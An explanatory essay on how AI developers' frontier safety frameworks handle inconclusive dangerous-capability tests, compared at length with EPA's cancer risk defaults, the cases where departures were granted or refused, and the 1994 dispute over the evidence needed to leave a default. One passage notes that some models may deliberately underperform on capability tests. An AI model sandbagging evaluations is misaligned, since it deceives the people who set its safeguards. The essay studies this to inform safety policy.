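# Default assumptions and case-specific analysis in AI capability threshold decisions

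## Default assumptions, capability thresholds and the choice between them

Before AI developers release a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. The results aren't always conclusive. A model may do well on some tests and badly on others, or it may get full marks on tests too easy to prove much. If the model is otherwise ready for release, the developer still has to choose safeguards to keep people from misusing or stealing it and to keep it from doing harm on its own. OpenAI faced this decision in August 2026. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in preparation, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. After more tests, it concluded in *Path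 to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had reached that level.

A default assumption is a general assumption used when evidence about the particular case is missing or inconclusive. One default is to treat every model as dangerous until tests rule that out, and another is to treat every model as safe until tests show otherwise. The alternative is case-specific analysis, which estimates the risk from evidence about what the particular model can do, who will have access to it, and how well its safeguards hold up under attack.

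### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary of defaults comes from American chemical regulation, and nuclear regulators have faced much the same problem of judging risks with little direct evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, limits pollutants in air and drinking water. Often nobody has studied a chemical well in humans, so the agency relies on general assumptions about how far results in rats or mice apply to people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has licensed and inspected US civilian nuclear plants since 1975. Its staff assess how reactors would withstand accidents and earthquakes that have rarely or never happened.

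The National Research Council (Research Council) is the main body through which the US National Academies advise the government, as its *Science and Decisions* explains. Its committees wrote the reports behind much of EPA's practice, starting with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. Writers on risk use "NRC" for both the Research Council and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sometimes with the same date. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung cite the nuclear regulator as "NRC, 1983" in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), while "the 1983 NRC report" in the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) is the Red Book.

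The 1994 National Academies report gives the fullest account of what defaults are for. It describes EPA as using "default options" when it lacks convincing scientific information about which of several competing theories is correct. These options do not bind the agency. McClellan (2003) describes them as generic approaches for use "in the absence of specific knowledge to the contrary".

A default isn't binding. A departure is a decision to set it aside in a particular case because the evidence meets a stated standard. People have long disagreed about how demanding that standard should be, and contributors to the National Academies report took opposite sides.

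### How a frontier safety framework works

AI developers have written similar rules into frontier safety frameworks, the public policies that set out how they will test for the most severe risks and respond to them. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It set required protections for each level of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if they weren't ready. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces later laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to frameworks of this kind.

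The steps are easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). However, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

OpenAI first looks for areas in which it can trace a causal path from something a model can do to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with older tools. In 2025, OpenAI listed three such areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, staff write a threat model describing who might do what with the AI model and how harm would follow.

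Developers derive a capability threshold from the threat model. This is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a model should get stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds for each area, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done with 2021 tools. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering or synthesis work for a threat without a human.

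Capability is easier to test than risk, but Koessler and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. American aviation authorities can require that failures which prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight-hours, but nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as reliably. Fixing a limit in advance also guards against companies' strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, an advantage Koessler and colleagues describe for limits on risk.

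OpenAI then runs automated evaluations on every model the framework covers. Each evaluation has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. If the result needs checking, the company can add "deep dives", such as probing by outside experts or studies in a real laboratory. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best software tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a way to get more out of it.

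A group of OpenAI's leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the tests and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that more research is necessary. The group sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them. A board committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

Safeguards are the last step. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring of users, and security against theft. A model at the Critical level needs them while it is still in development. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the remaining risk is small enough.

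Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same structure, with one useful addition. Its testers set an "alert threshold" below the level they consider dangerous, so that a model triggers an alert before it reaches that level. The gap between the two is a safety buffer. If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level, the company may reset the threshold.

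*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed all twelve frameworks and found their commitments so vague that company decisions were hard to predict. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied every competitor's best practices would still have scored only 54%.

### The two errors and the burden of proof

Much of the difficulty arises between testing a model and deciding what to do about the results. Ruling out a dangerous ability means showing with enough confidence that the model is below the threshold. Failing to rule it out doesn't show that the model is above the threshold, because the tests may have been weak. When tests leave the question open, a developer can err by imposing safeguards the model doesn't need or by missing a real danger.

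Unneeded safeguards can obstruct useful work and waste computing power. The knowledge that helps a terrorist make a pathogen overlaps with the knowledge that helps a researcher develop a drug, so a filter that blocks the first will block some of the second. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring system at about 20%. A missed danger could do far more harm, and that harm might be impossible to undo. But if the danger is improbable enough and the safeguards are burdensome enough, the safeguards will do more harm than they prevent.

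Finding that point requires numbers that AI developers mostly lack. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that nuclear engineering analysts usually express risk as a probability, while estimates in frontier AI are largely qualitative. Developers also learn slowly from experience, because a company that adds safeguards and sees no attack can't easily tell whether the safeguards stopped one or nobody was going to try.

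The Frontier Model Forum presents the "if-then" form of the frameworks (if a model reaches this ability, then apply these protections) as a way to avoid both errors, since developers neither pay for protections too early nor bring them in too late. That works as long as someone can tell whether the "if" is true. When nobody can, the default takes over:

| What the tests show | If the default is "below the threshold until shown above" | If the default is "above the threshold until ruled out" |
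|---|---|---|
| The model is clearly below | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards |
| The result is inconclusive | Ordinary safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
| The model is clearly above | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards |

The two defaults differ only in the middle row, where the choice of default determines the outcome. Under the first, anyone who wants stronger safeguards must produce evidence of danger, while under the second, a developer that wants to do without them must produce evidence of safety. A developer that benefits from the first default therefore loses nothing if its tests are too crude to detect a problem. Under the second, crude tests leave the extra safeguards in place, so the developer has a reason to pay for better tests.

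Existing frameworks differ in their default assumptions. Google DeepMind deems a model acceptable if its assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the listed levels, and it sets further conditions for models that have reached one. Its list of outcomes doesn't include an inconclusive assessment, so it has to rely on the alert threshold to cover that case. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, which shifts part of the burden onto the developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further in its industry-wide recommendations, under which a developer "should make a strong argument" for each threshold that the harm in question will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic adds that it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

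A chemical manufacturer that asks EPA to set a default aside bears the burden of proof and has to persuade the agency. But an AI developer acting under its own framework picks the default, runs the tests and itself judges whether the results are good enough. A strict default offers limited protection if the party it constrains also decides when the evidence is enough to set it aside. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts, who generally agreed that conflicts of interest could affect the process and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay under a limit.

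### Two kinds of uncertainty

Better evidence would reduce both errors, but how much it can help depends on what people are unsure about. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in rats at high doses, but people breathe in far less of it. On one theory, the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose and vanishes only at zero. On another, the body repairs small amounts of damage, so there is no risk below a certain dose. Doubt about which theory is correct is called model uncertainty ("model" here means a theory of how the harm comes about, not an AI model). The National Academies report uses this kind of choice as its example.

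People who accept the first theory may still disagree about how many extra cancers each unit of dose causes. This doubt about the value of a quantity within an accepted theory is called parameter uncertainty.

More data usually narrows parameter uncertainty, such as doubt about the slope of the dose-response line. It may barely reduce model uncertainty, which is doubt about which theory is right, because at very low doses any extra tumours would be hard to distinguish from those that rats get anyway. The usual way of reporting uncertainty can hide model uncertainty. An analyst who writes "between two and six extra cancers per million people" has allowed for doubt about the slope but assumed the theory is correct. If the other theory is right, the true number could be zero. EPA's defaults mainly address model uncertainty, where the agency has to choose a theory before there is enough evidence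 to settle which is right.

Running an AI test more often gives a more exact score, but it doesn't show whether a high score on written questions means that a novice could do the work at a laboratory bench. That is a question about the threat model. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have only limited evidence about how such harms would come about and lack the historical record that established industries have. A developer can therefore measure a model very precisely and still not know whether it is dangerous.

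### Defaults that aren't cautious, and defaults inside the analysis

Many defaults lean towards caution and some lean the other way, though people often use "default" as if it meant "worst case". Under OpenAI's framework, a smaller or modified version of a model that the company has already placed below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have grown significantly. This default favours release, and it is probably sensible because a company can't study every variant from scratch. The same framework has a cautious default for models that may deliberately underperform on tests. If testers can't overcome the problem, they can use a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

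Case-specific analysis also relies on default assumptions. Since February 2026 Anthropic has committed to publishing Risk Reports, which use evidence on its models' abilities, behaviour and safeguards to reach an overall judgement of risk. These reports are highly case-specific, but the policy behind them fixes several assumptions in advance. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic assumes an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from leading programmes. It compares what that attacker could do with the model to what they could do in a world with only the best AI of 2023. With a different attacker or comparison year, the same test results could support a different conclusion.

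Google DeepMind's default assumption about how much effort outsiders will make depends on the risk. For most risks, it assumes that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities, so it tests conservatively. For AI research, it assumes that no other group will put in significantly more effort than Google does, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence of how close a model is to the threshold.

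## EPA's cancer defaults and the chemicals that were granted or refused exceptions

In 1976, EPA issued interim procedures for assessing suspected carcinogens. The 1983 Red Book, a National Research Council committee's review of how federal agencies assessed risk, reported that the agencies were often vague about their assumptions. Outsiders found it hard to tell whether agency scientists were following their own guidelines. An agency could make cautious assumptions about one chemical and lenient ones about another, and nobody could be sure whether evidence or politics explained the difference.

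The committee wanted agencies to write down their defaults. It defined a default option as the one that, as a matter of risk assessment policy, appears to be "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary". Scientists can list the plausible theories, but when the evidence doesn't favour one, the choice depends partly on how much an agency wants to avoid underestimating a risk. The committee wanted agencies to admit where they had made such a policy choice rather than present it as a scientific finding. A later committee endorsed this reasoning in *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, the part of the 1994 National Academies report that deals with defaults. It warned that without written guidelines, assessors might choose their theories according to whether regulating a substance seemed politically feasible.

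EPA accepted the recommendation and, after more than two years of work, published its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1986). It had received 62 sets of public comments on the draft, 28 of them from corporations, and had sent the draft to its Science Advisory Board, a body of outside scientists that reviews the agency's technical work. Many commenters complained that EPA hadn't separated scientific fact from policy, and the board also asked for a clearer distinction. EPA responded by adding phrases such as "the Agency takes the position that" wherever it was making a judgement.

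### The main defaults and the gaps they fill

Studies of people have found measurable numbers of cancers from only a few chemicals, and they can detect only fairly large increases in risk. EPA's first default was therefore to treat a chemical that causes tumours in laboratory animals as a possible cause of cancer in humans. The default applied even to liver tumours in mice, which some strains often develop without exposure to any chemical. Many commenters thought EPA gave these tumours too much weight. EPA kept the default but listed findings that could weaken the evidence in a particular case, such as extra tumours that appeared only at the highest dose. As the National Research Council recounts, Congress had allowed no such flexibility for food additives in the Delaney clause of 1958, which bans any additive that causes cancer in animals.

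Animal species also differ in sensitivity, and scientists often don't know which one humans most resemble. When they knew, EPA used data from that species. Otherwise it gave the most weight to the most sensitive species, because humans might be just as sensitive. EPA converted animal doses to human doses using body surface area instead of body weight. Surface area grows more slowly than weight, so this method assumes that a person faces the same risk as a mouse at a lower dose per kilogram.

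The largest gap is between the doses in experiments and the doses in ordinary life. According to the National Academies committee, researchers can pick out a chemical's effect only when it gives cancer to somewhere between 1% and 50% of the animals. Regulators often care about risks near one in a million, which is 10,000 times smaller than 1%. EPA bridged the gap with the "linearized multistage procedure", which fits a curve to the animal data and becomes a straight line at low doses:

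extra risk = q × dose

Here q is an upper estimate of the slope. This is the linear no-threshold assumption, under which any dose above zero carries some risk.

EPA's biological argument for the straight line was that if a chemical speeds up a process that already causes some cancers, a small extra dose should add cancers roughly in proportion to the dose. But EPA called its estimate a plausible upper limit and acknowledged that the true risk "may be as low as zero". The National Academies committee pointed out that the default combined two scientific judgements, that the linear theory had substantial support and that it was more cautious than most of the plausible alternatives, with a policy judgement that EPA should choose a cautious theory when it was unsure.

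EPA allowed a departure from its defaults if there was "adequate evidence" that a chemical worked differently, but it never said what counted as adequate. The committee inferred from past decisions that EPA looked for a consensus among knowledgeable scientists and relied on the Science Advisory Board to say whether one existed. EPA replaced the 1986 guidelines in 2005. GAO's *Human Health Risk Assessment* (2006) noted that reviewers since 1994 had recommended that EPA more clearly indicate when it relies on defaults and how it chooses them.

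### Tumours that only male rats get

The clearest departure from EPA's defaults began when researchers found that unleaded gasoline caused kidney tumours in male rats, but not in female rats or in mice of either sex. Several industrial solvents and d-limonene, a component of orange juice, had the same effect. Under the defaults, the tumours counted as evidence that these substances might cause cancer in people. Because gasoline and several of the other substances were economically important, scientists studied the tumours extensively.

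*α2u-Globulin Nephropathy* (Swenberg, 1993) describes their explanation. A male rat's liver makes large amounts of a protein called α2u-globulin, which travels through the blood to the kidneys. The chemicals, or the substances the body converts them into, attach to the protein and make it harder for kidney cells to digest. The protein then builds up and kills some of the cells. Other cells divide to replace them, which gives mutations more chances to arise and spread.

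Researchers tested this account by giving d-limonene to male rats of an ordinary strain and of a strain called NBR, whose males don't make the protein. Cell division in the kidneys rose fivefold in the ordinary rats and didn't change in the NBR rats. Mice make a protein about 90% similar to α2u-globulin and still don't get the disease, which made it less likely that a related human protein would cause it in people.

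In 1991, EPA advised its assessors to disregard these tumours only if a chemical met every one of its criteria. EPA scientists explained in *Interpretation of male rat renal tubule tumors* that humans appear to be more like other laboratory animals than like the male rat. Assessors could ignore only the kidney tumours that resulted solely from the build-up of the protein, and they still had to consider any other way the chemical might cause cancer. Tetrachloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, also causes liver tumours in mice, so it remained under suspicion.

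EPA had good reason to require evidence on each chemical separately. Swenberg lists 32 substances that cause the kidney condition and five kinds of evidence for the explanation. Only three, including gasoline and d-limonene, had positive results of all five kinds. For 15 of the 32, researchers had reported only protein droplets in the kidney. Swenberg thought the explanation was very strong overall but still called for case-by-case analysis.

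The Science Advisory Board endorsed the policy and most scientists supported it. But in *An alternative hypothesis on the role of chemically induced protein droplet* (1992), Melnick argued that some of the data didn't fit the accepted account and that other mechanisms were plausible. The protein might carry chemicals to the kidney, where they release toxic products, and its build-up would then be a sign of the damage rather than the cause. Humans have other carrier proteins that might do the same thing, so the rat tumours could be relevant to people. Later studies by the US National Toxicology Program found that, for three chemicals, the amount of protein in the kidney was at best weakly associated with the number of tumours. None of this shows that people are in danger, but it weakens the causal account EPA relied on when it set aside a cautious default.

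### Methylene chloride, trichloroethylene and dioxin

The argument over methylene chloride, a solvent, was about the size of the risk. Mice and rats that breathed high concentrations developed tumours, but hamsters did not, and studies of people were inconclusive. Using its defaults, EPA estimated that continuously breathing air with 1 microgram of the solvent per cubic metre would cause cancer in 4.1 people per million.

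Researchers then built a mathematical model of how the body breaks down methylene chloride, which it does along two chemical pathways. The main pathway has a limited capacity, so at high exposures more of the solvent goes down the second. The model's results suggested that a product of the second pathway causes the tumours. That pathway is also less active in human tissue than in mouse tissue. The mice in the experiments had therefore probably produced much more of the harmful substance than people would at everyday exposures. After outside scientists and the Science Advisory Board reviewed the model, EPA cut its estimate to 0.47 per million, about a ninth of the original figure. It later made a similar adjustment for formaldehyde.

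The new model reduced EPA's model uncertainty, but its estimate depended on parameters such as the speed of each pathway in humans, and neither EPA nor the model's developers had considered how uncertain those were. The National Academies committee reports that, according to Portier and Kaplan's 1989 analysis of that uncertainty, EPA should have raised its original estimate if it wanted to remain cautious. A better account of how a chemical works can lower the best estimate of risk while leaving the upper end of the range unchanged or even raising it.

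EPA made no exception for trichloroethylene, a solvent used to remove grease from metal. It had based its risk estimate on liver tumours in a strain of mouse that is especially prone to them. The body turns trichloroethylene into a chemical that causes peroxisomes, small structures inside liver cells, to multiply. Some scientists proposed that this caused the tumours. If so, the risk to people might be much lower, because human liver cells may be much less sensitive to the process.

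The Science Advisory Board held a workshop on the idea in 1987 and judged it "plausible but unproven". The board declined to endorse departing from the default but encouraged more research. It also criticised EPA for not seriously evaluating recent studies of the mechanism. EPA never completed the draft assessment that the board had reviewed, and the old estimate was still in place when the National Academies committee wrote in 1994.

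EPA replaced its assessments of both solvents in 2011. For methylene chloride, an updated model that allowed for differences between people lowered the estimate again, to about 0.01 per million at the same concentration. For trichloroethylene, EPA concluded that the solvent causes cancer in humans, based mainly on kidney cancer among workers who had used it. If EPA had accepted the argument about mouse livers in 1987, it would have lowered its estimate for a chemical that it later concluded causes kidney cancer in humans.

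Scientists can doubt a default and still keep the number it produces, as they did with dioxin. The most toxic dioxin is one of the most potent carcinogens ever tested in animals. Research suggested that it acts by attaching to a particular receptor in cells, and in 1988 EPA asked the Science Advisory Board to review a proposal to revise the risk estimate for dioxin. The board agreed with EPA's criticisms of the default, the linearized multistage model, and thought that models based on the receptor were promising. But it found no scientific basis for changing the estimate, since the true risk could be lower or higher.

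The board added that EPA could choose a different number for policy reasons, as long as it didn't present the change as a scientific result. At a later conference, scientists agreed about the receptor but not about whether it justified abandoning the linear default at low doses. Knowing how a chemical acts justifies departing from that default only if the knowledge also implies a different relationship between dose and risk.

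### The chloroform case

Chloroform forms in drinking water when utilities add chlorine to kill germs. For each drinking water contaminant it regulates, EPA sets a health goal, at which it expects no harm, and an enforceable limit as close to that goal as feasible. If a chemical carries some cancer risk at every dose, the only harmless level is zero, and in 1994 EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform.

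An expert panel then concluded that chloroform was unlikely to cause cancer below a certain dose. High doses kill cells, and tumours can develop as the tissue grows back, which can't happen at doses too low to kill cells. EPA agreed in March 1998. It calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion, which included a thousandfold safety margin, and then proposed 300 because chloroform can also damage the liver at lower doses. But in December it issued a final rule with a goal of zero, even though it described the science behind the higher figure as "well founded". EPA said it needed to consult the Science Advisory Board before departing from a long-standing policy and couldn't do so before its legal deadline.

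The Chlorine Chemistry Council, a trade association, challenged EPA in court, and two advocacy groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and Physicians for Social Responsibility, joined the case (*Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Envt'l Protection Agency*, D.C. Circuit, 2000). EPA argued that the goal had no practical effect because it wasn't enforceable. The judges disagreed because it could raise companies' hazardous waste cleanup costs. At one site, EPA had set a cleanup target of 6 parts per billion on the assumption that chloroform is risky at any dose.

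In February 2000, on the day the court heard the case, EPA released a draft report in which the Science Advisory Board also concluded that a threshold was scientifically reasonable. EPA stopped defending the zero goal, but the court ruled on it anyway. Its full opinion, in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), is based on the Safe Drinking Water Act's requirement that EPA use "the best available, peer-reviewed science". EPA had set the goal at zero, which assumes that no dose is safe, after finding that chloroform has a safe dose.

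The court rejected EPA's reasons for waiting. It said EPA could consult its advisers and change its mind later, but couldn't ignore what it already knew just because future evidence might contradict it, since that is always possible. Calling the zero goal "interim" didn't change this. EPA also said it was unsure how much of people's chloroform exposure comes from drinking water. Depending on the answer, the goal should have been between 70 and 300 parts per billion, so the judges said this uncertainty might justify choosing 70 but not zero.

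The ruling left the linear default intact, and the industry hadn't challenged it. EPA's own policy was that the default no longer applied once there was enough evidence of a different mechanism, and the court held EPA to that policy. The decision also depended on a law that required EPA to use the best available science. An agency or company without that legal duty could keep a default after its own experts had rejected it, and a court might have no grounds to intervene.

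EPA withdrew the zero goal in May 2000 and set a new one in its *Stage 2 Disinfectants and Disinfection Byproducts Rule* (2006). J. J. Keller's *Maximum contaminant level goals for disinfection byproducts* (2022) lists the new goal as 0.07 milligrams per litre. This is 70 parts per billion, the most cautious figure in the range the court had discussed.

### What it took to get a departure

| Case | View of the Science Advisory Board | Time taken | Effect on EPA's position |
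|---|---|---|---|
| Male-rat kidney tumours | Endorsed the departure | 7 years from the hypothesis (1984) to the policy (1991) | Assessors may disregard the tumours |
| Methylene chloride | Accepted the new model | About 4 years from the model (1987) to the new estimate | Estimate cut to about a ninth |
| Trichloroethylene | Refused to endorse a departure | 24 years from the refusal (1987) to a new assessment (2011) | No reduction |
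| Dioxin | Found no basis for a new number | New study still in draft 6 years after EPA's request (1988) | No change by 1994 |
| Chloroform | Supported a threshold | Almost 8 years from EPA's finding (1998) to the new goal (2006) | Goal raised from zero to 70 parts per billion |

Pressure to depart from a default often came from outside EPA. Gasoline's economic importance helped bring about the research on rat kidneys, and manufacturers had to sue to get the zero goal for chloroform removed. According to the National Academies committee, dioxin was one of the few cases in which EPA itself began revising a cancer assessment because of new science. Companies had reason to pay mainly for research that might show their products to be safer than EPA assumed.

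That helps explain why every departure in the table made EPA's position less strict. Defaults near the top of the plausible range also leave more room for an estimate to fall than to rise. The committee stressed that new evidence could push an estimate above the default, but people exposed to a chemical rarely have the money to look for such evidence. If nobody else pays for the research, a regulator that waits for outsiders to bring evidence will hear mostly about cases where its default was too cautious.

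Review by the Science Advisory Board kept some plausible but unproven theories from displacing a default, but it took time and needed qualified staff. The committee expected EPA to cut back on hiring at salaries that would attract scientists able to judge whether a departure was justified. It also worried that more formal procedures would add to the delays. The effects of delay depend on which default is in force. While EPA waited on chloroform, companies faced the prospect of stricter cleanups than EPA's own science supported. If the default had assumed safety, the public would have carried the risk during those years.

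## The dispute over how much evidence should displace a default

EPA had never said how much evidence it needed to depart from a default, so the National Research Council committee that reviewed its methods in 1994 asked it to adopt principles for choosing defaults and for departing from them. The committee proposed no principles of its own because its members couldn't agree on any.

The members did agree on what EPA should care about, including public health, sound science, incentives for research and an orderly, open process. But these aims can conflict, because a method that protects people when the science is unclear will sometimes overestimate a risk. The members disagreed about whether EPA should use plausible models that make a serious underestimate unlikely, or aim for the estimate most likely to be true.

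The committee's members also disagreed about whether scientists should answer that question. Many thought that weighing values was a job for elected officials and their appointees, and that a recommendation from the committee would make a policy choice look like a scientific one. Others replied that refusing to recommend anything was also a policy choice. Three members set out two opposing positions in appendices to the report.

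### Finkel's "plausible conservatism"

In the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Adam Finkel argued for conservatism, by which he meant deliberately choosing an estimate that is more likely to be too high than too low. This choice is separate from how much society should spend to save a life. Two people could agree on the amount and still disagree about whether, when the risk is uncertain, it is worse to spend too much or to save too few lives. Finkel thought the public had made its preference clear, partly through laws such as the Clean Air Act, which requires "an ample margin of safety". He added that a regulator, unlike a scientist, can't suspend judgement without in effect accepting the current level of risk.

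An industry coalition had compared EPA's risk estimates to inflated predictions of how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport. Finkel thought the example supported his side, because most travellers would much rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late for a plane. If a traveller doesn't know whether there will be no queue at the ticket counter or a 20-minute one, and allows ten minutes as a compromise, she will miss the plane whenever there is a queue. She should therefore plan for the long queue as long as it is plausible.

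Under Finkel's proposal, EPA would ask knowledgeable scientists which competing models were plausible for chemicals in general and make the most cautious of these the default. For a few chemicals, the risk at low doses might be even higher than a straight line implies, but scientists didn't think this was generally true, so the straight line would remain the default. EPA would then estimate the uncertainty in the quantities in the model and let the official in charge decide how cautious to be about them. It would also check its estimates against any studies of people, which might rule out a cancer rate as high as the one predicted.

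EPA would depart from a default only on "persuasive evidence, as reflected in a general consensus of knowledgeable scientists", that the alternative had become the most cautious plausible theory. This is a demanding test. A less cautious theory can replace the default only when scientists agree that the default is no longer plausible. If most scientists came to believe that a chemical has a safe dose but still found the linear theory plausible, EPA would keep the linear theory. A more cautious theory can replace the default once scientists agree that it is plausible. Finkel acknowledged this asymmetry but expected the need for consensus to keep such changes rare.

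Finkel defended the consensus requirement as a middle course. Nobody could rely on a default that EPA changed whenever a scientist objected, but a default would never change if EPA waited for unanimity. He also believed that researchers had put far more effort into theories that would lower risk estimates than into those that would raise them. He saw this as a reason to start with a high estimate, since people were already looking for evidence to lower it.

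### Why a cautious estimate may barely exceed the average

Finkel also made a statistical argument for readers who wanted estimates that were right on average, without built-in caution. If EPA regulates many chemicals, the expected number of cancers depends on the mean risk of each one, so an estimate below the mean is too low even for someone who minds overestimates and underestimates equally. When uncertainty is large, the mean can be much higher than the middle of the range.

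Analysts often express uncertainty about a risk as a multiple, such as "within a factor of 10 either way". They usually represent this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. Let X be the median risk and s the standard deviation of the logarithm. Then

risk = X × exp(sZ)

where Z is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To find the mean risk, multiply exp(sz) by the height of the bell curve at each value z, which is proportional to exp(−z²/2), and add up the results. The two exponents combine as

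sz − z²/2 = s²/2 − (z − s)²/2

The term (z − s)²/2 describes the same bell curve moved along to s, and the area under it is still 1. That leaves the constant exp(s²/2), so

mean risk = X × exp(s²/2)

A standard error of a factor of 10 means that s = ln 10, or about 2.30, so s²/2 is about 2.65 and the mean is about 14X. Since 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations, the 90th percentile is X × 10^1.28, or about 19X. An analyst who reports the 90th percentile is therefore only about a third above the mean, although the figure can look like a nineteenfold exaggeration.

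The same formulas give the results for other amounts of uncertainty:

| Standard error | Mean | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | Where the mean falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1.3X | 2.4X | 3.1X | 64th percentile |
| Factor of 10 | 14X | 19X | 44X | 88th percentile |
| Factor of 25 | 178X | 62X | 199X | 95th percentile |

With a factor of 25, the 90th percentile is only about a third of the mean, so even a cautious-sounding estimate is too low on average. A small chance of a very high risk greatly raises the mean but hardly affects the median. Finkel's example was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. In a state with some high-radon areas, few homes may exceed 10 picocuries per litre of air, yet the average can reach 10 because a few homes have far more.

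Uncertainty this large is realistic. Finkel cited a 1977 finding that chance variation in a typical animal experiment can leave a chemical's potency uncertain across five orders of magnitude, at 90% confidence. If the distribution is lognormal, the standard error is a factor of about 33.

The argument is weaker when the uncertainty is small. When the uncertainty is a factor of 2, the 90th percentile is nearly double the mean, so reporting it does add caution. The mean also depends heavily on the probability of very high risks, where analysts have the least evidence. The formula doesn't apply when scientists are unsure which theory is correct. If the risk is Y under one theory and zero under the other, the mean is Y times the probability that the first theory is right, and scientists can only judge that probability subjectively.

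### McClellan and North's reply

Roger McClellan and Warner North responded in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted cautious defaults and thought EPA already chose them roughly as Finkel wanted. But they objected to using caution as the test for leaving a default, saying this would set "an excessively high hurdle" for new science.

Under Finkel's test, a cautious default could survive a great deal of evidence for a rival theory, because it is very hard to show that a theory is implausible at doses too low to study. McClellan and North predicted that researchers would stop looking for such evidence and that risk estimates would stay at the levels set by the defaults. They contrasted this with formaldehyde, for which studies of how the chemical reaches tissue had cut the upper estimate of risk nearly fiftyfold.

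They were also concerned about who makes policy. If scientists give officials a single number based on cautious assumptions, whoever chooses the assumptions has largely made the decision. McClellan and North wanted officials to see the range of estimates, decide how cautious to be, and take responsibility for that policy choice. They thought Finkel's traveller would likewise want to know that the drive normally takes about 30 minutes, that there is a 20% chance of delays adding 10 to 30 minutes, and that the chance of it taking more than an hour is below 5%.

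Finkel replied that a "best estimate" also contains value judgements. Animal experiments often cover both sexes of two species. EPA based its estimate on the most sensitive of these four groups, while critics wanted to pool all four to use more data. But if people resemble the most sensitive group, pooling underestimates the danger to them. When nobody knows which group people resemble, pooling the data is also a choice about which error to risk.

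The two sides agreed more than their tone suggests. Suppose scientists assign probability p to a chemical posing no risk and 1 − p to it posing a high risk, X. Neither side would report only the average, (1 − p)X, which is wrong whichever theory is true. McClellan and North would give officials both possibilities and their probabilities. Finkel would keep X as the official estimate until the consensus changed, but he would let officials loosen a regulation if they said openly that X was probably too high.

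McClellan and North were right that Finkel's test could protect a default long after most scientists had stopped believing it. Their prediction about research is less convincing. EPA already looked for scientific consensus before departing from a default, yet researchers still did the work on gasoline and methylene chloride that led to departures. EPA's test was, however, less strict than Finkel's. McClellan and North also offered no standard of their own. They would leave the decision to scientific judgement and outside review, so a company planning a study still wouldn't know how much evidence it needed.

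### Cautious screening and delegated decisions

The committee did agree on a way to limit the drawbacks of caution. The Clean Air Act listed 189 hazardous air pollutants, and EPA had neither the money nor the data to study them all in depth. The committee recommended starting with inexpensive screening based on cautious assumptions and doing more detailed analysis only where needed. EPA can stop if a chemical's risk looks trivial even under those assumptions. Otherwise, EPA has learned only that the chemical needs a closer look. This screening is safe only if the assumptions are in fact cautious, and the committee had some doubts about whether EPA's were.

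McClellan and North suggested matching the form of the risk estimate to the stage of the assessment. A single upper estimate would be enough for a chemical with little data, while the most important decisions would justify a full range of risks with probabilities. They knew of no major regulation that had been based on such an analysis.

Screening separates chemicals by how much is at stake. In *Default and Inference Options* (1998), James Wilson, a researcher at the think tank Resources for the Future, instead separated decisions by who makes them. He thought each side in the 1994 dispute was right about a different kind of decision.

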